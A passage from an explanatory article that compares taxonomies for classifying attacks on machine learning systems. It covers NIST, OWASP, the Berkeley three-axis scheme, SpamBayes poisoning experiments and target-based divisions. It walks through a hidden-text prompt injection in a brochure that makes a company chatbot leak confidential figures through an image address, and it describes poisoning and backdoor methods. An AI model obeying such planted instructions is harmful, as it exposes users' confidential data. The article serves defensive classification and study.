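# Classifying attacks on machine learning by target, mechanism and deployment location

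## Machine learning systems, the attacks on them, and what a taxonomy is for

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. This dependence on examples gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks, and the underlying computers keep all their old weaknesses as well. The study of these new openings is called adversarial machine learning, and it has grown quickly. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) counted more than 200 papers on such attacks in two years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, put the number of papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024 at more than 11,000.

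A taxonomy of attacks assigns each attack a label based on its description, and the label should have a practical use. Taxonomies in this field classify attacks largely by the component they target (the data, the algorithm, or the platform of software, hardware and services that runs the algorithm), the technical process they use, and where the attacked system runs.

### Two systems and the places an attacker can reach

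To build a spam filter for a company's mail, developers first collect messages that users have marked as spam or as legitimate. Software turns each message into numbers, called features, such as how often certain words occur or how many links the text holds. A learning algorithm then looks for parameters θ that bring the model's output h_θ(x) for a message x as close as possible to the user's label. *SoK*, a 2018 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, describes this as minimising a loss function, which measures how far predictions and labels differ. The developers test the model on messages they kept out of training, then install it on the mail server. When a new message arrives, software converts it to features, the model computes a score, and the server uses the score to decide whether to deliver the message or move it to the junk folder.

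A spammer can reach this system at more places than the inbox. If the filter keeps learning from new mail, every message the spammer sends may end up in the next training set. With a few accounts at the company's provider, they can also label messages by clicking "not spam". They can query the model by sending test messages to their own account and noting which ones land in the junk folder. The training code, the open-source libraries it loads, the stored model file and the mail server are also parts of the system, though they are harder to reach. Herpig's *Attack Surface of Machine Learning* divides such places into the training environment, the deployment environment and the outside world. It adds that the attack surface depends on the system's design, since a model that learns only after deployment has no earlier training set to corrupt.

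A chatbot that answers employees' questions from company documents has a longer supply chain. One firm trains a large language model on text from the internet, then adjusts it with written examples and human ratings so that it gives useful answers and withholds harmful ones. Another firm rents or downloads the model and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. When an employee asks a question, a search program finds matching documents in the company's store and adds them to the model's input, along with the system prompt and the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

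An attacker can plant text on web pages that the first firm will scrape, publish a doctored model for others to download, add a document to the store, or type a question. If the chatbot can also send e-mail or run commands, the attacker can reach whatever those tools can access. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so the model can treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction. They compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address.

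### The names of the attacks

The following definitions keep close to those of Vassilev and colleagues.

- *Evasion* changes an input to a finished model so that the output comes out wrong, as when a spammer misspells words until the message gets through.
- *Poisoning* interferes with training. The attacker inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters or the training process itself.
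- A *backdoor* is the product of a poisoning attack that leaves the model looking normal until an input contains a trigger of the attacker's choosing, say an odd phrase at the foot of an e-mail.
- *Model extraction* recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters, often through many queries.
- *Membership inference* establishes whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
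- *Prompt injection* exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to its own instructions. It is direct when the user types the text, and indirect when the text sits in a document or web page that the attacker controls.
- A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user writes to get around the restrictions on what a model may produce.
- *Denial of service by costly inputs*, or an energy-latency attack, feeds the model inputs that take far more computation and energy than normal ones, so that the service slows down for everybody.

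Some of these attacks can take little effort. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an extraction attack in which researchers rebuilt a commercially hosted credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. They also cite a poisoning experiment in which malicious records making up 8% of the training data changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by about 75% for half of the patients.

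Attack names describe different kinds of things. "Jailbreak" refers to a purpose and "prompt injection" to a process, so one message can be both. "Membership inference" refers to what the attacker learns but doesn't specify the method.

### Threat models and the three security properties

Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker being considered. A threat model specifies that attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For the spam filter, the attacker might be a spammer who wants to get one fraudulent invoice in front of an accountant, knows the filter's brand but not its parameters, and can send mail but not touch the server. A filter that withstands this spammer may still fail against an employee who can edit the training data. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for systems of this type. Four are control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use,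 and the source code. The fifth is the ability to send queries, and the sixth is a restriction, that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they know the model's internals, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Definitions of white-box differ. Vassilev and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for full knowledge of the system and call everything between that and black-box grey-box. Siva Kumar and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the algorithm or has the source code, and Papernot and colleagues require only some information about the model or its training data. A spammer who knows what kind of network the filter uses, but not its parameters, is therefore a grey-box attacker under the 2025 definition and a white-box attacker under the two older ones.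 Comparing results for "white-box attacks" across papers requires checking which definition the experimenters used.

Security engineers sort attackers' goals by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that results stay correct, and availability means that the service stays usable. Extracting the filter's parameters breaks confidentiality, getting the fraudulent invoice through breaks integrity, and flooding the chatbot with questions that take a lot of computation to answer breaks availability.

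The traditional meaning of integrity does not fit machine learning well. Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Evasion would not violate integrity under that definition, since the spammer modifies only their own message, yet the same document classifies evasion as an integrity attack. Papernot and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an integrity attack as one that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. The boundary between integrity and availability is still unclear. A poisoned filter that misfiles one supplier's mail has an integrity problem, but if it misfiles half of all mail, it also has an availability problem, because the staff will switch it off. Papernot and colleagues remark that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the system around it.

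Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for what others call confidentiality, and for generative systems they add a fourth category, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. There is a case for the addition, because a jailbreak that produces a forbidden recipe neither leaks a secret nor denies anyone service.

### List, tree and axes

Suppose an outsider sends the company a brochure, and somebody files it in the chatbot's document store. The brochure contains an instruction, in white letters on a white page, for the model to end its answer with an image whose web address contains the confidential figures from the conversation. When an employee asks about suppliers, the search program retrieves the brochure, the model includes the image in its answer, the employee's browser fetches the image, and the outsider's server receives the figures.

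A flat list would give this attack a single name. The list by Siva Kumar and colleagues has eleven entries and dates from before prompt injection had a name. The nearest entry is perhaps "reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a system do a task its makers never intended, but the outsider here sends no query. The list is also a poor fit for some attacks known when it was written. It separates altered inputs from altered physical objects, although both fool the model in the same way and differ only in where the attacker acts. An attack that swaps a model for a backdoored one during download could go under either "backdoor" or "supply chain".

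A tree divides attacks by one question, then divides each branch by another. The index that Vassilev and colleagues provide starts with the type of system, then gives the kind of violation, and ends with the attack. Indirect prompt injection appears in it three times, under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same identifier each time. They explain that one technique can serve several goals. This is true, but it also means that a person who has found the brochure and does not yet know what the outsider was after has three places to put it. When the same attack appears on several branches, the tree has usually combined two independent questions in one path.

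A multi-axis taxonomy treats such questions separately. Each axis is one question with a fixed set of answers, and every attack gets one answer per axis. The brochure attack would get "data" for the target (if the target is the component the outsider touches first), "prompt injection" for the mechanism, "cloud service" for the deployment location if the chatbot runs in one, and "confidentiality" for the property. If the outsider had wanted to plant a false answer instead, only the property label would change.

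Computer security had schemes of this form long before chatbots became a concern. Simmons, Ellis and Shiva describe one by Kjaerland that sorts intrusions by method of operation, target, source and impact. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, split an attack into five parts: the attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target, with an unauthorised result. They list 8 tools, 3 kinds of vulnerability, 11 actions, 7 targets and 5 results. These 34 terms give 9,240 possible combinations, too many to use as a flat list, though they concede that many pairings of action and target make no sense.

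The brochure case fits their 1998 scheme surprisingly well, given that nobody could have foreseen such an attack then. The vulnerability lies in the design, the target is data and the result is disclosure of information. The action is less certain, because the scheme lists "read" and "copy" separately and the outsider arguably does both. No tool on their list quite matches a document containing instructions for a language model.

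### What makes a taxonomy good

Howard and Longstaff judged their own scheme and its predecessors by six tests, citing a 1994 work by Amoroso. The categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no attack belongs to two, and together they should cover every possibility. They should be unambiguous, with definitions clear enough to settle a case, and repeatable, so that different people give the same attack the same label. They should also be accepted, meaning logical enough for a community to adopt, and useful, meaning that people learn something from applying them. In a taxonomy with several axes, exclusiveness and coverage apply to each axis separately.

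A taxonomy that does better on one test can do worse on another. Long lists of attack types fail on exclusiveness because their categories overlap. For example, a virus can contain a logic bomb, and the usual lists include both terms. Sorting by result alone (corruption, leakage, denial) does better, since many attacks fall into exactly one of these classes, but Howard and Longstaff found that so few categories give little insight. Adding an "other" category makes a taxonomy nominally complete but obscures what the named categories miss. Howard and Longstaff expected any taxonomy to fall short in some way, because it only approximates what it sorts.

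Howard and Longstaff also criticized schemes with several axes. In 1994, Landwehr and colleagues had sorted security flaws by how and when a flaw got into a program and where it was located. Howard and Longstaff called this "primarily a sophisticated list" because the categories had little logical connection with one another. They instead put the parts of an attack in the order in which an attacker has to go through them. Target, mechanism and deployment location do not obviously form such a sequence, so a scheme built on them needs some other justification. Real intruders also combine methods and so fall into several categories at once. Howard and Longstaff dealt with this by separating the attack from the incident, which may consist of many attacks, each with its own labels.

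Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reported using a taxonomy of attacks and incidents to sort 4,299 incidents from 1989 to 1995. Daigle (2001), in *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, examined Howard's work for the US Air Force and judged it satisfactory, but found that the organisations that gather reports of attacks collect only some of the information the taxonomy needs. Axes that depend on the missing information are of little use.

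### Useful to whom

Engineers want classes of attack that correspond to repairs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) defines a failure mode in this way, as the set of all incidents that the same concrete guardrail would detect or prevent. By that rule, the brochure used to steal figures and a brochure used to plant a false answer belong to the same class if one check on retrieved documents would stop both.

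Incident responders need to distinguish between attacks because each kind may need a different response. If data is stolen, they may have to warn customers, whereas a false answer may require them to search for the decisions that relied on it. Responders also need classes that fit the records they already keep. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating the attacks listed by Siva Kumar and colleagues as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration, a shared catalogue of general kinds of flaw rather than individual flaws in particular products. Siva Kumar and colleagues rate the severity of each machine learning vulnerability alongside the ratings for ordinary software, so that a report can trigger a familiar procedure. They report that Microsoft, where some of them worked, changed its development process to match.

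Regulators and lawyers ask what harm an attack caused and whether it broke any rules. *Classifying Cyber Events* (2019) reports that only two of the earlier taxonomies it reviewed directly proposed categories for the effect on the victim. For the question about rules, Siva Kumar and colleagues include a column that records whether the attacker violates access rights in the technical sense. They enter "No" for seven of the eleven attacks, including evasion, poisoning and model stealing, because the attacker sends queries or data much as any other user would. Howard and Longstaff would still count these as attacks, since the owner never approved the result. A lawyer applying a statute against unauthorised access has to start from that column, but an engineer choosing a defence can skip it.

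## Simple schemes and the first three-axis taxonomy

Labelling an attack on several axes takes more work than putting it in a single class, and is worthwhile only if somebody needs a distinction that the single class leaves out. Simple schemes sort attacks by when they happen or by the security property they break, or they rank the most serious risks.

### Training time or use time

The simplest scheme divides attacks into those at training time, which change what the model learns, and those at use time, which target the finished model. For a spam filter, this separates a spammer who sends mail to corrupt the next training set from one who misspells words to get a message past the current filter.

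The use-time class also includes model extraction, however, and an attacker who sends a thousand queries to rebuild the model has little in common with the spammer who misspells words. A cap on queries per account slows extraction but barely affects the spammer, who needs only one message to get through. The training-time class is just as mixed, since one attacker may poison the filter to let their own spam through later, while another may poison it to block a competitor's offers.

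Some attacks also involve both training and use. If a filter retrains every week on all the mail it receives, the messages it classifies one week become training data for the next. A backdoor needs both stages, because the attacker plants it in training and triggers it in use. Still, knowing the stage helps a defender judge whether the model needs repair. A training-time attack damages the model itself, so somebody has to retrain or replace it, while ordinary evasion leaves the parameters unchanged.

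### One class per security property

Sorting attacks by confidentiality, integrity and availability groups them by result. Misspelling spam to evade a filter and poisoning a filter to miss a particular spam message both count as integrity violations. Both put an unwanted message in the user's inbox, but deleting the message doesn't repair the poisoned filter.

Availability also groups attacks that need different responses. If inputs that take a lot of computation slow a chatbot down, the operator can block the sender, but if poisoned training mail has made a filter unusable, the operator has to find the bad mail and retrain the filter. Confidentiality covers both a stolen model and a disclosed patient record, although the first harms the model's owner and the second harms a patient who may never have used the system.

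### A ranked list: the OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of security risks for software developers. In August 2026, it released its current list for applications built on large language models (OWASP, 2026). The ten entries, in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure (leaks of system prompts and other material not meant for users), vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search layer behind retrieval-augmented generation), and improper output handling.

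The entry "Unbounded consumption" groups quite different attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers attackers who disrupt a service, run up its costs or clone its model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the text from the previous edition, explains that all these attacks depend on an application that lets users run excessive, uncontrolled queries. A limit on requests per user therefore hinders both a flood of requests and an attempt to clone the model. But some of the 2025 entry's fifteen countermeasures address only some of the attacks. For example, hiding the detailed probabilities behind the model's outputs makes cloning harder but does nothing against a flood of requests.

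The entries also overlap, because the list mixes processes such as prompt injection with results such as disclosure and design faults such as excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Misinformation may involve no attacker. A single attack could be classed under four of the ten entries. The brochure whose hidden instructions make a company chatbot leak figures through an image address uses prompt injection and discloses sensitive information. It enters through the document store, which falls under vector and embedding weaknesses. It also relies on a browser that fetches the image automatically, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that the new edition covers this under improper output handling.

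The rank numbers are unstable as labels. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation in 2026, so a log entry that reads "LLM07" is ambiguous without the year.

Unlike the stage or the property, a ranking can suggest where a small team should start. Its value depends on how OWASP arrived at the order. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners carries three quarters of the weight. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that a ranking by incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the risk, and the incident data alone are not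 enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Influence, violation and specificity

Computer security researchers had long sorted flaws and attacks by several independent questions when researchers at Berkeley applied the method to machine learning. Landwehr and colleagues sorted program flaws this way in 1994. In 2005, Hansman and Hunt classified attacks on computers and networks by method, target, vulnerability and payload. Simmons and colleagues later developed another such scheme, called AVOIDIT.

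The Berkeley taxonomy first appeared in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006). Their running example was an intrusion detection system, which classifies network events as normal or as intrusions. An attack gets one label on each of three axes.

- *Influence*: a causative attack alters the training process through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works by other means, such as probing the finished model.
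- *Security violation*: an integrity attack produces false negatives, meaning that the system accepts something harmful as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- *Specificity*: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of inputs. An indiscriminate attack succeeds with any member of a broad class, for instance any spam that gets through.

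With two labels per axis there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, speak of "at least eight" classes, since they regard each axis, and specificity most of all, as a spectrum. They fill every cell with an attack on a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to miss one planned spam | Train the filter to block one particular message |
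| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to miss any one of several spams | Train the filter to block normal mail broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one particular inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam | Flood any of several inboxes |

The causative integrity attack is the least obvious. A spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words a message contains cannot tell the two apart. If it learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it will also let the pitch through. The spammer must make sure the filter retrains before the campaign starts.

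*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker obtains secret information from the learner. The taxonomy then has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cells. Membership inference is an exploratory privacy attack. In a causative privacy attack, the attacker would have to tamper with the training data so that the finished model reveals more than it otherwise would.

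The boundary between integrity and availability attacks shifted between versions of the taxonomy. In the 2006 version, an availability attack caused enough false negatives and false positives to make the system useless. The 2010 version ties availability mainly to false positives, meaning legitimate input that the system rejects. If an attacker poisons a spam filter until it sorts mail more or less at random, that is an availability attack under the 2006 definition. Under the 2010 definition it could count as both an integrity and an availability attack, because spam gets through and legitimate mail is blocked. Huang and colleagues use the 2006 wording in their list of definitions and something close to the 2010 wording in the explanation that follows, so two readers could label this attack differently.

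Howard and Longstaff had objected that the categories in Landwehr's scheme had little logical connection with one another. The Berkeley axes are less open to this objection, because each corresponds to a part of a game between defender and attacker. In the version by Huang and colleagues, the defender chooses a learning algorithm H, and the attacker chooses procedures A(train) for corrupting the training data and A(eval) for corrupting the data the model later receives. The algorithm produces a model f from the training data, and the defender then compares the model's predictions f(x) with the true labels y. Influence determines which procedures the attacker can use, since an exploratory attacker cannot use A(train). The other two axes determine what the attacker gains, since the violation sets which kind of error benefits the attacker and the specificity sets how many inputs this applies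 to.

The axes also helped to organise defences. Against causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues proposed regularisation, which penalises complicated models so that a few odd training examples have less effect on the result. Against exploratory attacks, they proposed hiding information about the model. For targeted attacks, especially causative ones, they suggested adding some randomness to the boundary between normal and harmful inputs, because uncertainty about the boundary's position makes it harder for an attacker to get one particular input onto the wrong side. They called this part of their work speculative, but it shows how axes can save effort, since one defence can cover a whole row of the table instead of a single cell.

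### Poisoning SpamBayes

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that learns from the words in messages. In practice, spammers mostly attacked such filters by disguising their messages, which is an exploratory integrity attack. Huang and colleagues write that the taxonomy motivated their group's analysis of SpamBayes, and that they found causative attacks more compelling to study. The group had already reported the experiments in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues.

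The filter gives each word w a raw spam score:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The filter pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, then combines the most significant word scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages that score up to 0.15 legitimate, those above 0.9 spam and the rest "unsure".

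In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam and trains the filter on them, and each message slightly raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary. If "invoice" appears in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and 40 of 5,000 legitimate ones in the training set, its raw score is 0.2. After 101 attack messages, the score is about 0.73. A word that had appeared in two legitimate messages and no spam would go from 0 to about 0.98. Rare words are therefore the easiest to corrupt, but they are less likely to appear in the messages the attacker wants to block.

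The attack is causative because it works through the training data, even though the attacker controls neither the labels nor the message headers. It violates availability because the filter classifies legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". It is indiscriminate because it affects almost any message written in the same language.

Nelson and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron e-mails. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups and did considerably more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. An idealised version contained every possible word and quickly led the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam. Nelson and colleagues judged that with 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training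 set, all three versions reduced accuracy so much that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because each attack message that contains a dictionary is very long. At 204 messages, or 2% of the set, the Usenet version held about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. At 1% it would still have held about three times as many. Nelson and colleagues point this out, and add that the number of messages is the more visible feature. A filter that capped the length of the messages it learned from would probably have forced the attacker to send many more.

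Changing only the specificity gives what the paper calls a focused attack. A contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and employees. The customer's filter learns to associate those words with spam and sends the bid to the junk folder. In the experiment, the attacker sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000 and targeted 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages. The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Guessing 30% of each target's words changed the label of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

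Changing the violation from availability to integrity instead would require a stronger attacker. Nelson and colleagues assumed that all attack mail enters training as spam, which can only make words more suspicious. To get spam into the inbox directly, the attacker would need some of their messages to enter training as legitimate mail. The three labels do not reflect this difference in difficulty.

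The violation label is also open to argument. A spammer may attack a filter's availability to annoy users until they switch it off and see all the spam. The immediate effect is lost mail, but the spammer's aim is one normally associated with an integrity attack. A consistent classification has to label the attack by its immediate effect and record the reason for it separately.

### What the three axes leave out

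The dictionary attack and the focused attack have different specificity labels, but Nelson and colleagues show that they are two cases of one calculation. The attacker has some idea p of which words the next legitimate message m will contain, and chooses the attack message a that maximizes the expected spam score E[I_a(m)]. An attacker with no idea includes every word, which gives the dictionary attack, while an attacker who knows the message includes only its words, which gives the focused attack. The taxonomy has no axis for this difference in the attacker's knowledge. Barreno and colleagues (2010) assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often has at least partial information about the training set.

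There is also no axis for the component attacked. An outsider can ruin a filter by mailing dictionaries to it, and an employee can do the same by editing the stored training file. Both attacks are causative, indiscriminate and directed at availability, but screening incoming training mail defends against the first, while restricting access to the file defends against the second. Replacing the finished model file on the server fits the taxonomy even less well. It leaves the training data untouched, so it isn't causative, and "exploratory" is a poor description of swapping a file. The older computer-security schemes did record this information. Landwehr and colleagues had a category for where in the system a flaw sits, and Hansman and Hunt had one for the target.

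How a violation is classified depends on which system the label refers to. Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for attacks on the learner and call an attack on the computers behind it an "intrusion". Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who adds junk traffic to a network while its anomaly detector is training, so that the detector later misses a denial-of-service attack. This is an integrity violation for the detector because it misses something harmful, but the network's customers suffer a loss of availability. A single violation label records only the effect on the detector.

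The taxonomy also has no axis for where the system runs, though Barreno and colleagues saw that this could matter. They note that when many organisations use the same publicly available classifier, an attacker can test an intrusion on one copy and expect the others to let it through. This makes exploratory attacks easier than they would be against a filter trained separately at each site. Location seems to matter less for poisoning SpamBayes. Nelson and colleagues expected their attacks to work about equally well on a company-wide filter and a personal one, but they did not compare the two experimentally.

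*A Taxonomy and Survey of Attacks Against Machine Learning* (Pitropakis, Panaousis and colleagues, 2019) calls the 2011 version an excellent basis that has over the years become "less able to cover newer approaches", but gives no example. The taxonomy it proposes instead keeps the specificity axis and renames causative and exploratory attacks "poisoning" and "evasion", with almost the same definitions. It adds the attacker's knowledge, the type of learning algorithm, whether several attackers collude and whether the attack uses game theory.

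The knowledge axis fills a gap, but its printed definition has a slip. An attacker is white-box if they know both the true labels and the algorithm, and grey-box if they know one "or" the other. In the paper's logical notation, this "or" includes knowing both, so every white-box attacker is also grey-box.

In another respect, the newer scheme covers less than the one it criticises, because it has no place for the privacy attacks that entered the taxonomy in 2011. Pitropakis and colleagues consider only poisoning and evasion, and they measure an attack's effect by the errors it causes. The "algorithm" axis records whether the victim sorts inputs into known classes or groups them into clusters, but not whether the attacker reached the data, the model or the machine. Pitropakis and colleagues begin by observing that organisations process data locally, at the edge of the network or in the cloud,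 but none of their categories records which.

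## What is attacked: data, algorithm or platform

The Berkeley taxonomy has no good label for an attack that replaces a model file on a server, because it does not classify attacks by the component the attacker reached. A target axis does this by dividing a machine learning system into data, algorithm and platform. Many attacks fit two of these categories, because an attacker often reaches one component to damage another.

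### The assets in each target

| Target | Assets |
|---|---|
| Data | Training examples and their labels; fine-tuning examples and human ratings; documents in a retrieval store; inputs from users and sensors |
| Algorithm | The learning procedure and its settings; the model's architecture and weights (its learned parameters); the decision rule that turns a score into an action |
| Platform | Libraries and frameworks; the software that serves the model; processors and memory; storage and networks; cloud accounts and keys |

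Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The decision rule is easy to overlook, but someone who raised SpamBayes's spam threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 would let more spam through without changing the training mail or the word scores.

Putting the learning procedure and the weights in one class obscures a difference that matters for recovery. If an intruder has altered the weights, the operator can restore a backup, but if the intruder has altered the training code, retraining will produce another bad model. *Securing AI-based Healthcare Systems using Blockchain Technology* (2022) separates the two, listing data, the classifier or algorithm, and the learned model as the three areas that attackers target, but it doesn't include the platform.

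Leaving out the platform ignores many known flaws. *Artificial Intelligence Security Framework* (Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese-language report from a research institute under China's industry ministry, counted 37 published vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning framework. One security company, 360, had found 24 of them. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine learning code repositories. The most frequent problems were denial of service, poor checking of inputs and buffer overflows (writing past the end of a reserved block of memory), all familiar from ordinary software.

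### Published versions of the division

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks into those on data, the model and the execution environment, meaning the software or hardware in which the model runs. Data includes both training data and the inputs a trained model receives. The paper's only example of an attack on the execution environment is tampering with the storage that holds the model. The framework separately records whether the attacker works through software, hardware or a sensor, so the method of inducing a fault in a chip is clear, but the framework doesn't specify which target such an attack belongs to.

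*A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on systems that combine several models with databases and other software. It classifies them as attacks on the algorithm, the software or the hardware, rather than on data, algorithm or platform. It defines an algorithmic attack as one that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs during training or use, so data poisoning falls in the same class as model extraction. The platform is split into two classes, software and hardware. This split suits engineers who maintain the machines, because a developer can patch a library, while a flaw in a memory chip may last as long as the chip does.

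NIST once classified attacks by target but later dropped this dimension. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 draft for NIST by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, lists the targets as the physical domain, the digital representation and the machine learning model. These are stages in the flow of information. A car's camera films a road sign, software turns the picture into numbers, the model classifies it, and the car brakes. The physical domain covers both ends of this flow, the sensor and the braking. The list of targets does not include libraries or servers, and training data appear only under the attacker's techniques. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues have since updated. The main dimensions of the new taxonomy are the type of learning method, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities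 and knowledge.

Among government frameworks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has the wording closest to data, algorithm and platform. It divides the risks inherent in AI into those from models and algorithms, from data, and from AI systems. "Systems" covers programming interfaces, libraries, toolkits, computing infrastructure and the supply chain. But the framework covers risks of every kind, not only attacks, so it lists unexplainable decisions, careless labelling and foreign export restrictions on chips alongside backdoors and poisoning.

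TC260 published a second version in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it adds a category for wider social effects such as job replacement. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that the new version classifies vulnerabilities as an application security risk, separate from technical and data risks. The new version may therefore no longer count all platform flaws as inherent risks.

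Wei and colleagues name data, algorithm and platform as core components of an AI application, along with a fourth, business, which means the service that customers deal with. Their scheme organises defences, and a defence often belongs to a different component from the one it protects. For example, they place a daily limit on calls to a speech recognition service under business security, although one purpose of the limit is to stop people from copying the model.

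None of these schemes consists of exactly data, algorithm and platform. The three terms are a convenient common denominator, not an established standard.

### Entry component and affected component

The schemes also disagree about particular attacks. Breier and colleagues class evasion as an attack on data because the attacker manipulates the input, while TC260 lists it under models and algorithms because the model produces the wrong output. Both classifications are reasonable, but they use different criteria.

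Some schemes switch between the two questions. Breier and colleagues class model stealing as an attack on the model, although the attacker only sends queries. It would be an attack on data by the reasoning they use for evasion. They also class membership inference as an attack on the model, although the attacker sends queries to learn something about the training data, and the model is only the component that leaks it.

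Recording two components for each attack removes the need to choose a single target. The entry component is the one the attacker touches first, and the affected component is the one whose behaviour or secrecy the attack ultimately compromises. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) similarly maps attacks to the components they target and groups impacts by the components they affect.

The following procedure assigns both labels.

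1. List the system's assets and decide where the system ends. Losses beyond that boundary, such as money paid on a fraudulent invoice, belong to the attack's impact.
2. Find the first asset that the attacker supplies, alters or reads. Its class is the entry component. Sending a query counts as supplying input data.
3. Follow the effect from one asset to the next.
4. Find the last asset that ends up altered, gives wrong results for the input it receives, stops working or loses a secret. Its class is the affected component.

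The table compares the result with two of the published schemes. TC260 does not name every attack, so some of its entries are the nearest match.

| Attack | Breier and colleagues | TC260 | Entry → affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Data | Models and algorithms | Data → algorithm |
| Poisoned training data | Data | Data | Data → algorithm |
| Model stealing by queries | Model | Models and algorithms | Data → algorithm |
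| Membership inference | Model | Data (leakage) | Data → data |
| Inputs that waste computation | Data | AI systems | Data → platform |
| Break-in to alter a stored model | Execution environment | Models and algorithms | Platform → algorithm |

Neither published scheme consistently classifies attacks by point of entry or by affected component. TC260 uses the affected component for every attack except poisoning.

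*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) has the published scheme closest to the two labels used here. It sorts attacks into data → data, data → model, model → data and model → model. Poisoning is data → model in that scheme and would be data → algorithm here. Membership inference is model → data, because the first term refers to the component that leaks information, not the one the attacker touches. Model extraction is model → model, but the second model is the attacker's own copy, which is not part of the victim's system. The arrows describe how information flows between data and models, and no term covers the platform, so the scheme has no category for a break-in to a model server.

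The two labels are still coarse. Three different attacks in the table are all labelled "data → algorithm", and almost anyone who attacks over the internet without breaking into a machine enters through data. Naming the asset as well helps, because developers can inspect training examples for weeks but have to handle a user's input within seconds. Noting whether the attack changed the weights also helps, because it shows whether the model needs repair.

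### Three ways to plant the same backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a company's spam filter to pass any message that contains an odd phrase. They can add messages with the phrase to the training set, marked as legitimate. The entry component is data and the affected component is the algorithm. The entry label does not record the later message that triggers the backdoor.

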